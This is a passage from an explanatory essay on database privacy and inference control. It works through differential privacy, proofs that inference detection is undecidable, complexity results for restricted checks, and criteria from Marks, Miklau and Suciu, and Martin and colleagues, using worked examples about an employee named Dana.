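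The signatories reply that this was a success, and that to call such an inference a breach is "to define science to be a privacy attack". The predictor had learned how surnames, places and ethnicity go together in the population, which is what census data is for. If a voter moves across the country, the prediction may change even though the voter is the same person, so it is not a fact about that person taken from their census form.

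The two sides compare different things. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of comparison. A prior-to-posterior comparison measures how much a release changes what a reader believes about a person. A counterfactual comparison measures how much the released result depends on that person's record being in the data. The smoking studies change beliefs about Mr S a good deal, but his record had no effect on their results.

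The signatories are persuasive about public statistics, since a rule against learning general truths would defeat the purpose of collecting them. But their argument redefines a breach without changing what the reader learns. An insurer would raise Mr S's premium whether or not he took part in a study. In a company or an army, the owner has also marked certain conclusions HIGH in advance. It is also a general truth that red badges at Site B mean the chip project, but that does not protect Dana's secret.

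Saeidian and colleagues try to keep the before-and-after comparison while allowing a release to reveal general truths. They propose that a release may reveal features of the data that someone who knew the true distribution could predict, but must hide unpredictable ones. The average height of a great many women is predictable in this sense, so publishing it breaches nobody's privacy, even if it gives someone the last fact needed to calculate Terry Gross's height.

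Their measure, pointwise maximal leakage, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which a release raises the probability of any possible database. They prove that if the leakage never exceeds a limit ε, the release cannot make any reader certain of a feature whose min-entropy is above ε. The result covers all readers who consider the same databases possible, whatever probabilities they assign to them, so it replaces an assumption about what readers know with one about which facts anyone could have known. But it rules out only certainty, and the designer must correctly identify a range of distributions that includes the true one. A reader who did not know the average still learns Gross's height.

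### What differential privacy promises Dana

Dwork's own way around the theorem was to stop promising that nothing bad will be learned. With Frank McSherry she defined differential privacy, which promises that a person's own record will make little difference. A randomised mechanism *M* is ε-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(D<sub>1</sub>) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(D<sub>2</sub>) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible outputs and every two databases D<sub>1</sub> and D<sub>2</sub> that differ by the presence of one record. The smaller ε is, the less any single record can matter.

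Suppose Dana's company publishes how many of its staff have a degree in chip design. One person can change the count by at most 1, so noise with a typical size of 1/ε is enough, as Dwork shows. The noise follows a symmetric exponential distribution, which makes small errors more likely than large ones. With ε = 0.1, the published figure is typically off by about ten.

The best-informed reader possible knows the degrees of everyone except Dana. Say this reader thinks there is a 50% chance that she is counted. The true count is 199 without her and 200 with her. Since e<sup>0.1</sup> ≈ 1.105, any published figure is at most 1.105 times as likely in one case as in the other. The reader's odds that Dana is counted can therefore rise from 1:1 to at most 1.105:1, which is a 52.5% chance.

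| ε | Largest factor, e<sup>ε</sup> | Highest chance after a release, starting from 50% | Typical noise in a count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 50.2% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% | 10 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 1 |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.2 |

Privacy loss adds up over repeated answers. Ten counts with fresh noise and ε = 0.1 each amount to one release with ε = 1, because a reader can average out the noise.

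The definition does not mention readers, so the owner can prove that a mechanism satisfies it without knowing anything about K. Someone who has the hint about Terry Gross can still work out her height, but could have done so almost as well if she had kept her record out of the database. In Dwork's example, an insurer that consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross is about equally likely to accept her whether or not it contains her record.

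Researchers disagree about whether this promise involves hidden assumptions. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) cites several studies by researchers who consider the protection too weak when records are correlated, as on Bob's ward. Tschantz and colleagues argue for a causal reading of the definition, in which changing Bob's record alone barely changes the output, whatever process produced the data. The stronger claim that readers' beliefs about Bob barely change does need an assumption, such as that his record is independent of the others or that readers already know all the others. The 52.5% limit for Dana relied on the second assumption.

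Correlation matters even more when the secret belongs to the organisation. Suppose the company hired all 200 of its chip designers for a chip project and wants to hide that the project exists. Without the project, the true count would be 0. A reader who infers that the project exists whenever the published figure is above 100 will almost never be wrong. With noise of typical size ten, a true count of 0 has about a 1 in 44,000 chance of being published as more than 100.

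The definition permits this. For a group of *c* people, the factor e<sup>ε</sup> becomes e<sup>ε*c*</sup>, which for 200 people and ε = 0.1 is e<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million. To limit the factor for the whole group to the 1.105 that protects Dana, the company would need ε = 0.0005 and noise of about 2,000, ten times the number it is reporting. Dwork and Naor expected the limits to weaken this way because they wanted databases to reveal facts about large groups, but here the secret is a fact about the group.

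Differential privacy also cannot make the staff directory both private and useful, because the useful information is about one person. A directory that gave nearly the same answer whether or not it contained Dana's record would satisfy the definition, but nobody could use it to find her.

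## Why no program can detect every inference

Suppose a defender such as Dana's employer overcame the problem of outside knowledge by interviewing people at both sites until it had all of K in a file, including what a red badge means. It would then only have to check whether any secret follows from the file and the staff directory together, which seems like something a computer could do.

A program can detect the inference of Dana's secret, because the deduction takes one step, but no program can detect inferences for every file, release and secret. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program gives the right answer on every input. Detecting inferences is undecidable if K may contain any statement of first-order logic, the standard formal language built from "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is".

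Goguen and Meseguer noticed this difficulty early, in *Unwinding and Inference Control* (1984). They left open where the rules of inference come from, which might be logic, statistics or expert knowledge. According to Ashby and colleagues, Goguen and Meseguer remarked that for most systems of interest, the question of whether someone can infer a fact *b* from a set of facts *A* is at best semidecidable. A program can confirm every "yes" to a semidecidable question, but may run forever when the answer is "no".

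A 1990 paper by Bhavani Thuraisingham, who wrote the 1987 policy on outside knowledge, showed that the general inference problem is unsolvable, according to Thuraisingham's later summary in *Data Mining, National Security, Privacy and Civil Liberties*. In *Data and Applications Security*, Thuraisingham recalls that John Campbell of the US National Security Agency called this one of the important developments in database security, and that it led researchers to examine narrower classes of the problem. The National Science Foundation (2004) seems to refer to the same result in the abstract of a grant for follow-up research, and adds that the earlier work used recursion theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. None of these summaries gives the definitions or the proof, so they do not establish which databases, rules and users the theorem covers.

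### From released answers to entailment

Stouppa and Studer's *A Formal Model of Data Privacy* provides a model for following the proof. An ontology in this model is a finite set of first-order sentences. The ontology O is the background knowledge K written as such sentences. The list V contains each query the system has answered, together with its answer. A query may ask for a list of items or for a yes or no. A yes-or-no query may also get the answer "unknown", because a system's information can be incomplete.

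A reader who has O and V does not know what else the system holds. An ontology P is possible, as far as this reader can tell, if it is consistent, includes all of O and would give exactly the answers in V. The certain answers to a secret query *q* are those that every possible ontology gives:

certain(*q*) = ⋂ ans(*q*, P), taken over all possible P.

Privacy holds for *q* if *q* has no certain answer or its certain answer is "no". Under this definition, a reader may learn with certainty that Eli is not on the chip project. A defender who wants to prevent this can add "Eli is not on the chip project" as another secret.

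There are infinitely many possible ontologies, so a program cannot check them one at a time. Stouppa and Studer replace them with a single canonical ontology, C:

1. Start with every sentence in O.
2. For each query answered "yes", add the query as a statement. For each one answered "no", add its negation.
3. For each query answered with a list, add one statement for every item on the list.

An attacker learns nothing extra from an "unknown" answer, because C entails a statement exactly when every possible ontology does. Every possible ontology entails all of C, so whatever follows from C follows from each of them. Conversely, C is itself a possible ontology, so whatever follows from all of them follows from C. To find out whether a secret leaks, the defender therefore only has to check whether C entails it.

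In Dana's case, O contains three sentences:

- Red(Dana)
- ∀*x* (Red(*x*) ∧ At(*x*, B) → Chip(*x*))
- ∀*x* (Red(*x*) ∧ At(*x*, A) → Maintenance(*x*))

The query "Where does Dana work?" returns B from the directory, so the third step adds At(Dana, B). Together, the four sentences entail Chip(Dana). Without the directory, C is the same as O, which does not entail Chip(Dana).

Some real readers can infer more than the model's reader. In the model, the answer B adds the statement that Dana works at Site B, but not that she works nowhere else. People who know that a list is complete can also reason from what is missing. *Inference From Visible Information And Background Knowledge* (2015) studies such readers, who see some tables in full and combine them with background knowledge about all the tables.

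### Secrets that depend on a theorem

Stouppa and Studer conclude that privacy is undecidable in general because entailment is. The quickest proof uses a system that has released nothing to a reader who knows nothing. O and V are empty, so C is too, and the secret can be any first-order sentence φ. An empty set entails φ exactly when φ is valid, meaning true in every situation, as "Dana works on the chip or she does not" is. A program that detected every leak would therefore separate the valid sentences from all the others, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

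This may look like a trick. A valid sentence is hardly a secret, and a system that released nothing has not leaked anything.

A small change to the proof meets the objection. Let *r* be the directory entry "Dana works at Site B" and let *s* be the secret "Dana works on the chip". The reader's whole K is one sentence:

if *r* and φ are both true, then *s* is true,

where φ is any sentence on an unrelated subject. Before the release, *r* may be false as far as the reader knows, so *s* does not follow. The release of *r* leaves the reader with "if φ, then *s*". If φ is valid, the reader can deduce *s*. If φ is not valid, it is false in some situation, and *s* can be false there too, so the secret is safe. The directory leaks exactly when φ is valid, and no program can decide that for every φ. The defender has all of K in a single line and still cannot rely on a program to check it.

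The sentence φ could state, for example, that a finite list of axioms implies some mathematical conjecture. A perfect leak detector could then determine whether any given conjecture follows from those axioms. Employees are unlikely to know a fact of this kind about Dana. The proof shows that a program that accepts every possible K must handle such cases. It leaves open whether a program could handle the simpler facts that employees do know.

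### Confirming leaks and confirming safety

Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every statement entailed by a set of first-order sentences has a finite proof from them. A program can therefore generate all the proofs from C, shortest first, and if the secret follows from C, it will eventually reach a proof of the secret. Rowe's *Inference-security analysis using resolution theorem-proving* describes a similar tool, which starts from facts and rules that an attacker presumably knows and derives their consequences. When such a search reaches a secret, the designers have found a leak. If an unrestricted search has found nothing after a week, there may be no proof, or the search may not have reached it yet.

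The program could also look for a counterexample, a situation where everything in C is true and the secret is false. One counterexample proves that the release is safe. The program can check the finite situations one by one, but some safe releases have only infinite counterexamples.

Suppose K contains the sentences "Every employee mentors exactly one colleague" and "Nobody has two mentors." In any finite company, it follows that Dana has a mentor. If there are 500 employees, for example, they mentor 500 different people, which is the whole staff. But in an infinite company, Dana could be employee 1, who mentors employee 2, who mentors employee 3, and so on forever, with nobody mentoring employee 1. First-order entailment has to hold in infinite situations too, so the two sentences do not entail that Dana has a mentor. A search for a proof will therefore never succeed, and neither will a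 search for a finite counterexample, because none exists.

Real companies are finite, so a reader can use a counting argument to draw the conclusion that the proof search misses. A defender can instead consider only finite databases, which reverses the asymmetry and suits a cautious defender better. The program can now eventually certify any safe release by listing finite databases until it finds one that fits C and makes the secret false. But it can no longer confirm every leak, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can confirm every sentence that is true in all finite situations.

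A limit on the size of the database makes the problem decidable. If the company has at most 500 employees and a fixed set of tables, a program can in principle check every possible database. But 500 employees form 250,000 ordered pairs, so a single table of who mentors whom has 2<sup>250,000</sup> possible contents. A program that checked them one by one would never finish in practice.

### John's office and a computer called mars

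Designers would also like to check a database for possible leaks before anyone fills it. Stouppa and Studer describe this as a second privacy problem, that of deciding whether the definition of what users may see prevents leaks whatever the data. Ishihara, Morita and colleagues prove in *An Equational Logic Based Approach to the Security Problem against Inference Attacks* (2006) that a problem of this kind is undecidable for object-oriented databases, where users obtain data by calling small programs known as methods.

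In their example, computer(*x*) returns the machine that employee *x* uses, and location(*x*) returns the room where machine *x* stands. A third method finds an employee's office by combining the two:

office(*x*) = location(computer(*x*)).

The layout of the network is top secret, so users may call computer and office but not location. A user learns that computer(John) = mars and office(John) = A626. The user also knows how office works, and so can infer that location(computer(John)) = A626. Replacing computer(John) with mars gives location(mars) = A626, which is secret.

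Now suppose that location and office are open and computer is secret. The user learns that mars is in room A626 and that John's office is A626. The user can't be certain that John uses mars, because another machine, perhaps called neptune, may be in the same room.

Ishihara and colleagues assume that users know the results and the code of the methods they may call, and that they reason with four rules about equality: everything equals itself, equality works in both directions, things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and equals can replace each other inside a larger expression. A query is insecure if, on at least one database, a user can work out a result that the query would give. A program can confirm that a query is insecure by trying larger and larger databases until it finds one where this happens, but no program can recognise every secure query.

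The proof uses a puzzle that the logician Emil Post showed to be undecidable. The puzzle consists of two lists of strings of 0s and 1s, and a solution is a sequence of list positions that spells the same string from both lists. (Ishihara and colleagues use a variant in which the sequence must start with position 1.) In their example, the lists are 101, 00, 11 and 1, 100, 011. The sequence 1, 3, 2 solves it:

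- From the first list, 101 + 11 + 00 = 1011100.
- From the second list, 1 + 011 + 100 = 1011100.

Ishihara and colleagues show how to turn any such puzzle into a database design. A database with this design can contain a chain of objects encoding a sequence of positions followed by a string. One method follows the chain and returns an object marked "ok" if the positions spell that string from the first list, and another does the same for the second list. The secret is the result of a third method, which users may call only on two "ok" objects. A user can therefore learn the secret in some database with this design exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that recognised every secure design would also recognise every puzzle without a solution, which is impossible.

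They also offer a conservative detector, which never passes an unsafe release but may reject safe ones. It works with classes such as Employee, Host and Room instead of individual people, machines and rooms. If a user might infer the location of one machine, the detector treats the user as able to infer the location of any machine in that class. If a user with this exaggerated ability still cannot work out a query's result, the query is secure. In the example where John's computer is secret, the detector correctly passes the query computer(*x*).

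The detector always finishes, because each step makes the expression under study smaller, but it can be slow. With nine classes, methods that take two arguments and expressions nested three deep, the upper bound on its worst-case running time includes a factor of 10<sup>33</sup>. The detector may finish much sooner on ordinary designs.

The detector makes no errors for one family of designs. Ishihara and colleagues call a definition or query linear if no variable appears in it twice. They prove that if the query and every method definition are linear, the detector rejects only insecure queries, so security is decidable. Repeating even one variable in the query can remove this guarantee. In the proof based on Post's puzzle, every method definition is linear, but the query runs both checking methods on the same *x* to test whether one chain satisfies both lists.

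For some other kinds of database, programs can determine before the data exist whether secrets could be inferred. Zhang, at the University of Toronto, presents algorithms that test whether published data could reveal any answer to a secret query with certainty, whatever the private database contains.

### What restricted checks cost

Defenders can also keep the problem decidable by restricting what K may contain. One of the simplest useful restrictions allows only functional dependencies, rules that the values in some columns determine the value in another. *Controlling FD and MVD Inferences in Multilevel Relational Database Systems* (Su and Ozsoyoglu, 1991) gives the example of a company where employees of the same rank earn the same salary. Ranks are secret and salaries are top secret. A user with only a secret clearance knows their own rank and salary, so they can infer the salary of everyone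 else at that rank.

Detecting such leaks is easy. A dependency is safe if at least one column on its left side has a level at least as high as that of every column on its right. Su and Ozsoyoglu prove that if every dependency on the designer's list passes this test, so does every dependency that follows from them. The designer therefore only has to check the original list, even though exponentially many dependencies can follow from it.

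Fixing the leaks is harder. Suppose column B has the highest level, followed by C, A and D, and there are four dependencies:

- A and B fix C.
- C fixes A.
- B and C fix D.
- A, C and D together fix B.

Only the last one leaks, because users cleared for A, C and D can infer B. The designer could raise A to the level of B, but then users cleared for C could infer A. Raising C to the level of B closes the leak without opening another.

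Each increase hides data from people who were allowed to use it, so the designer wants to hide as little of value as possible. Su and Ozsoyoglu prove that finding the best repair by this measure is NP-complete. A program can quickly check whether a proposed repair works and how much of value it hides, but nobody knows a method that finds the best one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because the sets of columns that reveal secrets can overlap. If several secrets each follow from a different set of open columns, the designer must hide at least one column from every set, and hiding a column that belongs to several sets may protect all of their secrets at once. Su and Ozsoyoglu nevertheless give an exact algorithm, since they expect most databases to have few dependencies.

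Detection is also hard in other settings. Böttcher's *Inferring Secret Information in Relational Databases* proves that it is NP-hard to find leaks that arise when query answers are combined with conditions the data must satisfy. NP-hard means at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

A richer K might describe how concepts relate to each other. Description logics are formal languages for this, and the best-known basic one is ALC. It can define a chip designer, for example, as an employee who works on some chip. Stouppa and Studer show that detecting leaks in ALC is as hard as ordinary reasoning in it. If no definition is circular, even indirectly, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It then needs only a moderate amount of memory, but every known method can take exponential time. If definitions may be circular, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every method must take exponential time in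 the worst case.

Stouppa and Studer also claim that checking takes only polynomial time for relational databases in which K consists of two kinds of rule. One kind requires that whenever certain rows exist, certain other rows exist, and the other requires two values to be equal whenever certain rows exist. The queries may use "and" and "there is", but not "or", "not" or "for all".

Their method uses the chase, a procedure that starts from the released facts and repeatedly applies the rules. If a rule requires a row with an unknown value, the chase adds one with a placeholder. When no rule adds anything new, the certain answers to the secret query are those that contain no placeholders.

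The claim is too broad, because the chase may never stop. Suppose every employee must have a manager who is also an employee. The chase gives Dana an unknown manager, then gives that manager an unknown manager, and so on without end. The polynomial-time guarantee, which Stouppa and Studer take from work by Ronald Fagin and colleagues, requires the rules to be weakly acyclic. Roughly, a newly invented value can never lead back to the column that caused its invention. The rule about managers violates this condition, but a rule such as "every employee has a desk" meets it.

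Stouppa and Studer's theorem has no such condition, but it cannot hold without one, because database theorists proved in the early 1980s that no program can decide what follows from arbitrary rules of these kinds. *Obtaining Information about Queries Behind Views and Dependencies* (Chirkova and Yu, 2013) includes the condition in its algorithms for a related problem. With it, the time needed grows polynomially with the amount of data, as long as the rules and queries stay the same.

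Researchers have found families of rules for which a program can decide the problem even when the chase never ends. *Balancing expressiveness and inexpressiveness in view design* (2020) leaves open whether a program can always decide if there is a way to answer a required query without disclosing a given secret.

| What K or the design may contain | Problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any first-order sentences | Does this release leak? | Undecidable; a program can confirm leaks |
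| Any first-order sentences, finite databases only | Does this release leak? | Undecidable; a program can confirm safety |
| ALC with circular definitions | Does this release leak? | EXPTIME-complete |
| ALC without circular definitions | Does this release leak? | PSPACE-complete |
| Weakly acyclic rules | Does this release leak? | Polynomial in the amount of data |
| Functional dependencies | Do these levels allow a leak? | One check for each dependency |
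| Functional dependencies | What is the cheapest repair? | NP-complete |
| Object-oriented methods | Could any database leak? | Undecidable |
| Linear object-oriented methods and query | Could any database leak? | Decidable |

### Detectors that refuse when in doubt

Although no program can be right about every release, one can still block every unsafe release if it is allowed to withhold some safe ones. For example, a defender could give a program an hour to find a situation in which the reader's outside knowledge K and the release are true but the secret is false. The system releases the data only if the program finds one. This detector always finishes, and it never allows a release from which a reader with that K could prove the secret.

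Any conservative detector for an undecidable problem must wrongly reject infinitely many safe releases. If it wrongly rejected only finitely many, a programmer could list them as exceptions and have a perfect detector, which cannot exist. But these releases may all be contrived cases like the one that depends on a mathematical conjecture. The theorem gives no estimate of how often a detector would wrongly reject a staff directory or a payroll, so a defender has to test for that.

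Some practical detectors miss inferences. UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems* describes one that audits users' queries and the results for five types of inference, but not for every possible one. Its alarms are useful, but users may still have inferred something when it raises none. The paper also calls the general inference problem NP-complete, which can be true only of a restricted version, since NP-complete problems are decidable.

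Readers cannot solve undecidable problems either, and any first-order deduction they complete is a finite proof. A program could therefore avoid undecidability by checking only proofs of up to, say, 50 lines, although the number of proofs grows very quickly with their length. This would guard against all readers who reason no further than that, but the defender needs evidence that readers stop there, just as for any assumption about what they know. The check would also cover only strict deduction, and Ishihara and colleagues concede that nobody can formalise an attacker's whole way of reasoning.

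Other undecidability theorems in computer security concern different questions. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no program can decide in every case whether a user could ever acquire a certain access right. Researchers have since made similar arguments about filtering the output of language models.

Inference is undecidable even when K is known. K is empty in the simplest proof from first-order logic, and Ishihara and colleagues specify everything their users know. A defender who escapes undecidability still has to deal with outside knowledge. For example, when John's computer is secret, the conservative detector passes the query computer(*x*), because some other machine might be in room A626. A user who knows that mars is the only machine there can infer that John uses it. Ishihara and colleagues exclude this inference by assuming that the system hides its full list of objects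 from users, but a user who has been inside the room can make the inference without the list.

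## Controls that do not need a list of what users know

Nobody can list everything a user knows, including details such as which computers are in room A626. Several researchers therefore looked for guarantees that an owner could give from the data alone, or from a rough limit on what readers know. Each guarantee they found holds only for certain kinds of readers, and often Dana's colleague is not one of them.

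### Checking the two ends of a chain

Donald Marks proposed checking only where an inference starts and ends, rather than collecting a set of inference rules that designers can never know is complete. In logic, *A* materially implies *B* if there is no case in which *A* is true and *B* is false, even if the two are unrelated.

In Marks's argument, as Ashby and colleagues summarise it, a reader may start from LOW data, reason through facts that are not in the database, and arrive at HIGH data that is in it. The system cannot check the intermediate steps, but it holds the data at both ends. If each step follows from the one before, the LOW data must imply the HIGH data. The system can therefore look for a row that has the LOW property but lacks the HIGH one. If it finds one, the implication is false, and Marks concludes that no chain of reasoning connects the two, with or without outside knowledge.

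Marks (1996), in *Inference in MLS database systems*, describes this as "the first assurance that outside knowledge does not assist in circumventing the inference controls". ("MLS" stands for multilevel secure.) His method uses knowledge discovery, an automated search for patterns in data, to find the implications that lead from LOW to HIGH. For a single table, the owner can easily check for such implications by grouping the rows by all their LOW values and looking for a group whose rows all have the same HIGH value.

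At Dana's company, the test is whether everyone at Site B works on the chip. Eli works at Site B but does payroll, so the implication is false and the directory passes. The colleague who has seen Dana's red badge can still read the directory and infer that she works on the chip.

The argument wrongly assumes that a chain starts only from the LOW data. The colleague starts from two facts, the directory entry and the badge, and uses the rule that people at Site B with red badges work on the chip. Eli has no red badge, so he is not an exception to that rule. The test cannot examine the rule because the database has no data on badges.

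A narrower guarantee still holds if everything a reader knows from outside is true and none of it mentions Dana. If this knowledge let the reader deduce from "Dana works at Site B" that she works on the chip, the same reasoning would apply to everyone else at Site B, including Eli, who does not work on the chip. True premises cannot entail a false conclusion, so as long as Eli is at Site B, general knowledge about sites, badges or chips is not enough to deduce Dana's project from her site. But seeing her badge once is enough, and insiders have many chances to see details like that.

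The owner cannot close this gap by adding names to the LOW conditions, because the test would then find an implication for every secret. For example, the company has only one Dana, so "everyone called Dana works on the chip" is true in the database, and a similar statement is true for every other named person.

The test has other limits:

- It is all or nothing. If 199 of the 200 people at Site B worked on the chip, Eli alone would be enough for the directory to pass, although a reader could guess right 99.5% of the time.
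- It reacts to coincidences, as Marks accepts. If the three people hired in May all happen to work on the chip, the test objects to the hiring dates, even if nobody could have reasoned from one to the other.
- It depends on the current data. If Eli and everyone else at Site B outside the chip project left, the implication would become true.
- It covers only secrets that are in the database.

### Records that matter to both the secret and the release

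*A Formal Analysis of Information Disclosure in Data Exchange* (Miklau and Suciu, 2006) sets a standard that also covers probabilities. It adapts Claude Shannon's definition of perfect secrecy, under which seeing an encrypted message does not change an eavesdropper's beliefs about the original.

In their model, a reader has a list of every record the database might contain and gives each one a probability of being there. The records are independent, so the presence of one says nothing about the presence of another. The owner wants to publish a view *V*, which is the answer to some query, and to protect the answer to a secret query *S*. The secret is safe if

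P(*S* = *s* | *V* = *v*) = P(*S* = *s*)

for every possible answer *s* to the secret query and every possible content *v* of the view. The owner does not need to know which probabilities readers assign, because the aim is to satisfy this equation for all of them.

Miklau and Suciu found an equivalent test that does not involve probability, so nobody has to check infinitely many sets of probabilities one by one. A record is critical for a query if deleting it changes the query's answer in at least one possible database. They prove that *S* is safe from *V* for every distribution with independent records exactly when no record is critical for both.

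A table of assignments might cover two employees, Dana and Eli, and two projects, the chip and payroll. There are four possible records. Each employee can have one project, both or neither, so there are 16 possible databases. If each record independently has a 50% chance of being in the table, all 16 are equally likely.

Suppose the secret is who works on the chip and the company publishes who works on payroll. The two chip records are critical for the secret and the two payroll records are critical for the view. No record is critical for both, so the secret is safe. For example, the chance that Dana alone works on the chip is 1/4, and it remains 1/4 after the company reveals that Eli alone works on payroll.

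Suppose the company publishes the names of everyone who has a project, and the secret is which projects have any staff. All four records are critical for both lists, even though neither list connects a person with a project, because deleting the only record in a database empties both. By the theorem, the secret is not safe. The chip is the only project with staff in 3 of the 16 databases, a chance of 19%. If the published list names only Eli, three databases remain, and the chance rises to one in three, or 33%. This is because a short list of names suggests a small database, and a small database probably has fewer projects.

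The proof uses a fact about polynomials. Let *x* be the probability that the database contains the record that lists Dana as working on the chip, and *y* the probability that it contains the one for Eli. "Dana works on the chip" has probability *x*, and "somebody works on the chip" has probability *x* + *y* − *xy*. The probability of any yes-or-no statement about the database is a polynomial of this kind, in which no variable is squared and only the probabilities of critical records appear.

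If two statements are independent, the probability that both are true equals the product of their probabilities. But if both polynomials contain *x*, their product contains *x*<sup>2</sup>, which the probability that both are true cannot contain, so the two must differ for some values. With *x* = *y* = 1/2, both statements are true with probability 1/2, while the product is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Learning that somebody works on the chip raises the probability that Dana does from 50% to 67%. If the two statements share no critical record, they depend on separate, independent records, and their probabilities multiply.

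The theorem also shows that a secret that is safe from each of several views stays safe when users combine them, because no view shares a critical record with the secret. Miklau and Suciu describe a company that sends one partner a list of names and departments, and another a list of departments and phone numbers. If each department has four people, the two partners together have a 25% chance of guessing any person's number. The criterion prevents this because each list fails it separately.

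The criterion is so strict that it rejects any total or average that covers a record relevant to the secret, so an owner who wants to publish statistics needs another method, such as differential privacy. Exact checking is also slow in the worst case, even for simple queries. Miklau and Suciu suggest a conservative detector that compares the parts of the two queries and rejects the view if a part of one could match the same record as a part of the other. They expect few false alarms.

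#### Links between records

The criterion is strict, but Dana's directory still satisfies it. Her site is in one table and her project in another, so no record is critical for both. The colleague knows that if Dana is at Site B, she works on the chip, and this knowledge links a record in the first table to one in the second. The criterion assumes that records are independent, so it doesn't cover readers who know such links. Miklau and Suciu call this assumption a limitation and leave arbitrary correlations as an open problem.

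They can, however, take account of a stated piece of prior knowledge K. The test then compares the reader's probabilities given K with those given K and the view. The secret is safe for every distribution with independent records exactly when someone can divide all the possible records into two groups with these properties:

- K consists of one statement about the first group and a separate statement about the second.
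- For a reader who knows K, the view adds information only about the first group.
- For a reader who knows K, the secret adds information only about the second group.

"If Dana is at Site B, she works on the chip" is about two records and cannot be split into separate statements about each. The records for her site and her project must therefore be in the same group, and the criterion now rejects the directory, but only because the owner has declared what the colleague knows.

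Ordinary knowledge can have the same effect. If everyone knows that each employee has at most one project, publishing that Eli works on payroll reveals that he does not work on the chip. With such a rule, Miklau and Suciu compare employees instead of single records, so the view and the secret must not both have critical records about the same person.

Knowledge of the database's size is even more damaging. If readers know that it has exactly, at least or at most a certain number of records, no secret is safe from any view, except in trivial cases where the answer is always the same. This is because each record that is present makes every other record less likely to be present. Nearly everyone knows some such limit, for example that a hospital has fewer than a million patients.

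Extra knowledge can also protect a secret. Suppose the secret is whether Dana has any project, and the view shows whether anybody works on the chip. Only the record that puts Dana on the chip is critical for both. If the company first announces that she is not on it, the view reveals nothing more about the secret. The announcement is also a disclosure, and the owner has to decide whether it is acceptable.

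#### Relaxing the standard

Miklau and Suciu later worked with Nilesh Dalvi on a standard that permits tiny leaks. In *Query Evaluation on a Database Given by a Random Graph*, Dalvi lets the number of possible names and other values grow without limit while the expected size of the database stays the same. A release counts as a leak only if the probability of the secret does not approach zero as that number grows.

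This permits far more, but users can defeat it by pooling their information. Suppose the company expects to have 100 assignments. If a user knows only that "Dana has a project", or only that "somebody works on the chip", the chance that Dana works on the chip is vanishingly small. If the user knows both, the chance rises to about 1 in 101, because the two statements may refer to the same one of about 100 records.

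In *Privacy in Database Publishing*, Deutsch and Papakonstantinou instead drop the assumption that records are independent. They ask whether a new view would reveal anything about the secret that earlier views have not, whatever the reader already believes about it. In their example, a conference has published the names of its four reviewers and its two subcommittees. The secret is who reviewed a certain paper, and any of the 15 non-empty sets of reviewers is possible. The conference then publishes which reviewers and which papers belong to each subcommittee. The paper's subcommittee has only two reviewers, so three sets remain. A reader who also knows that every paper has exactly two reviewers can narrow these to one set.

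In the stricter version of the guarantee, readers may also have any beliefs about the rest of the database. A new view is then safe only if every state of the database that was possible before remains possible. Unless the secret was already certain, the owner can publish only what readers could already have worked out. This agrees with the earlier proofs that a useful release leaks to someone.

The milder version assumes that readers consider any two databases containing the same secret equally likely. This assumption doesn't hold for Dana's colleague, who knows that some sites are more likely than others if Dana works on the chip and has a red badge. Under either version, a program can decide whether a view is safe for a given database, but no program can decide in general whether a view would be safe for every database.

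### Readers who know at most *k* things

*Worst-Case Background Knowledge for Privacy-Preserving Data Publishing* (Martin, Kifer and colleagues, 2007) describes a method for an owner who does not know what readers know. The owner assumes only that a reader has at most *k* pieces of outside knowledge, picks a value for *k*, and calculates the worst disclosure that could result from any *k* pieces.

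In their example, a hospital wants to publish its patients' diagnoses for research. It divides the patients into groups and shuffles the diagnoses within each group. In a group of five men, two have flu, two have lung cancer and one has mumps. In the model, readers know who is in each group and everything about those patients except their diagnoses. Without further knowledge, readers consider every way of matching patients to diagnoses within a group equally likely, so they give each of the five men a 2/5 chance of having flu.

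A piece of knowledge is an implication, "if all of these statements are true, then at least one of those is true", where each statement gives one patient's diagnosis. "Ed does not have flu" can be written as "if Ed has flu, then Ed has ovarian cancer", because the table gives each patient only one diagnosis. Martin and colleagues prove that a finite list of such implications can express anything a reader might know about the table.

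There are a great many possible lists, but the worst ones have a simple form. Let *A* be a statement such as "Charlie has flu". Martin and colleagues prove that some worst list consists of *k* implications that all lead to the same statement: "if *A*<sub>1</sub>, then *A*", "if *A*<sub>2</sub>, then *A*", and so on. Each of these rules out only situations in which *A* is false, so it can only make *A* more likely. With such a list, the probability of *A* becomes

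P(*A*) / (P(*A*) + P(none of *A*, *A*<sub>1</sub>, …, *A*<sub>*k*</sub> is true)).

Suppose a neighbour knows that Hannah has had a flu shot and that her husband Charlie has not. If Hannah has flu, then Charlie almost certainly has it too. Two of the five women in Hannah's group have flu, so the chance that neither Hannah nor Charlie has it is 3/5 × 3/5 = 9/25. Charlie's chance rises from 2/5 to (2/5) / (2/5 + 9/25) = 10/19, or about 53%.

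Martin and colleagues state that, for this table, knowing a single implication can raise the probability of a diagnosis to at most 10/19, but their formula gives 2/3. If a reader knows that Ed, a man in the same group as Charlie, does not have flu, only three of the group's diagnoses could be his, and two of those are lung cancer. A reader who also knows that Ed does not have mumps can be certain that he has lung cancer.

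A table is (*c*, *k*)-safe if no *k* implications can raise the probability of any patient's diagnosis to *c* or more. If a table fails, the owner can merge groups, which never makes the worst case worse but leaves researchers with less detail. The owner does not need to know which implications a reader has, and the time needed for the check grows in proportion to the number of groups and to *k*<sup>3</sup>. Calculating what a reader with a given list of implications could infer is much harder, because a typical case is more complex than the worst one. That problem is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting all the solutions to an NP-complete problem.

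Martin and colleagues tried the method on census records of 45,222 adults, with occupation as the secret. For a given *k*, implications revealed only a little more than exclusions such as "Ed does not have flu". An owner who already guards against exclusions would not need to make the groups much coarser to guard against implications too. The records distinguish 14 occupations, so 13 exclusions are enough to identify anyone's occupation, whatever the grouping.

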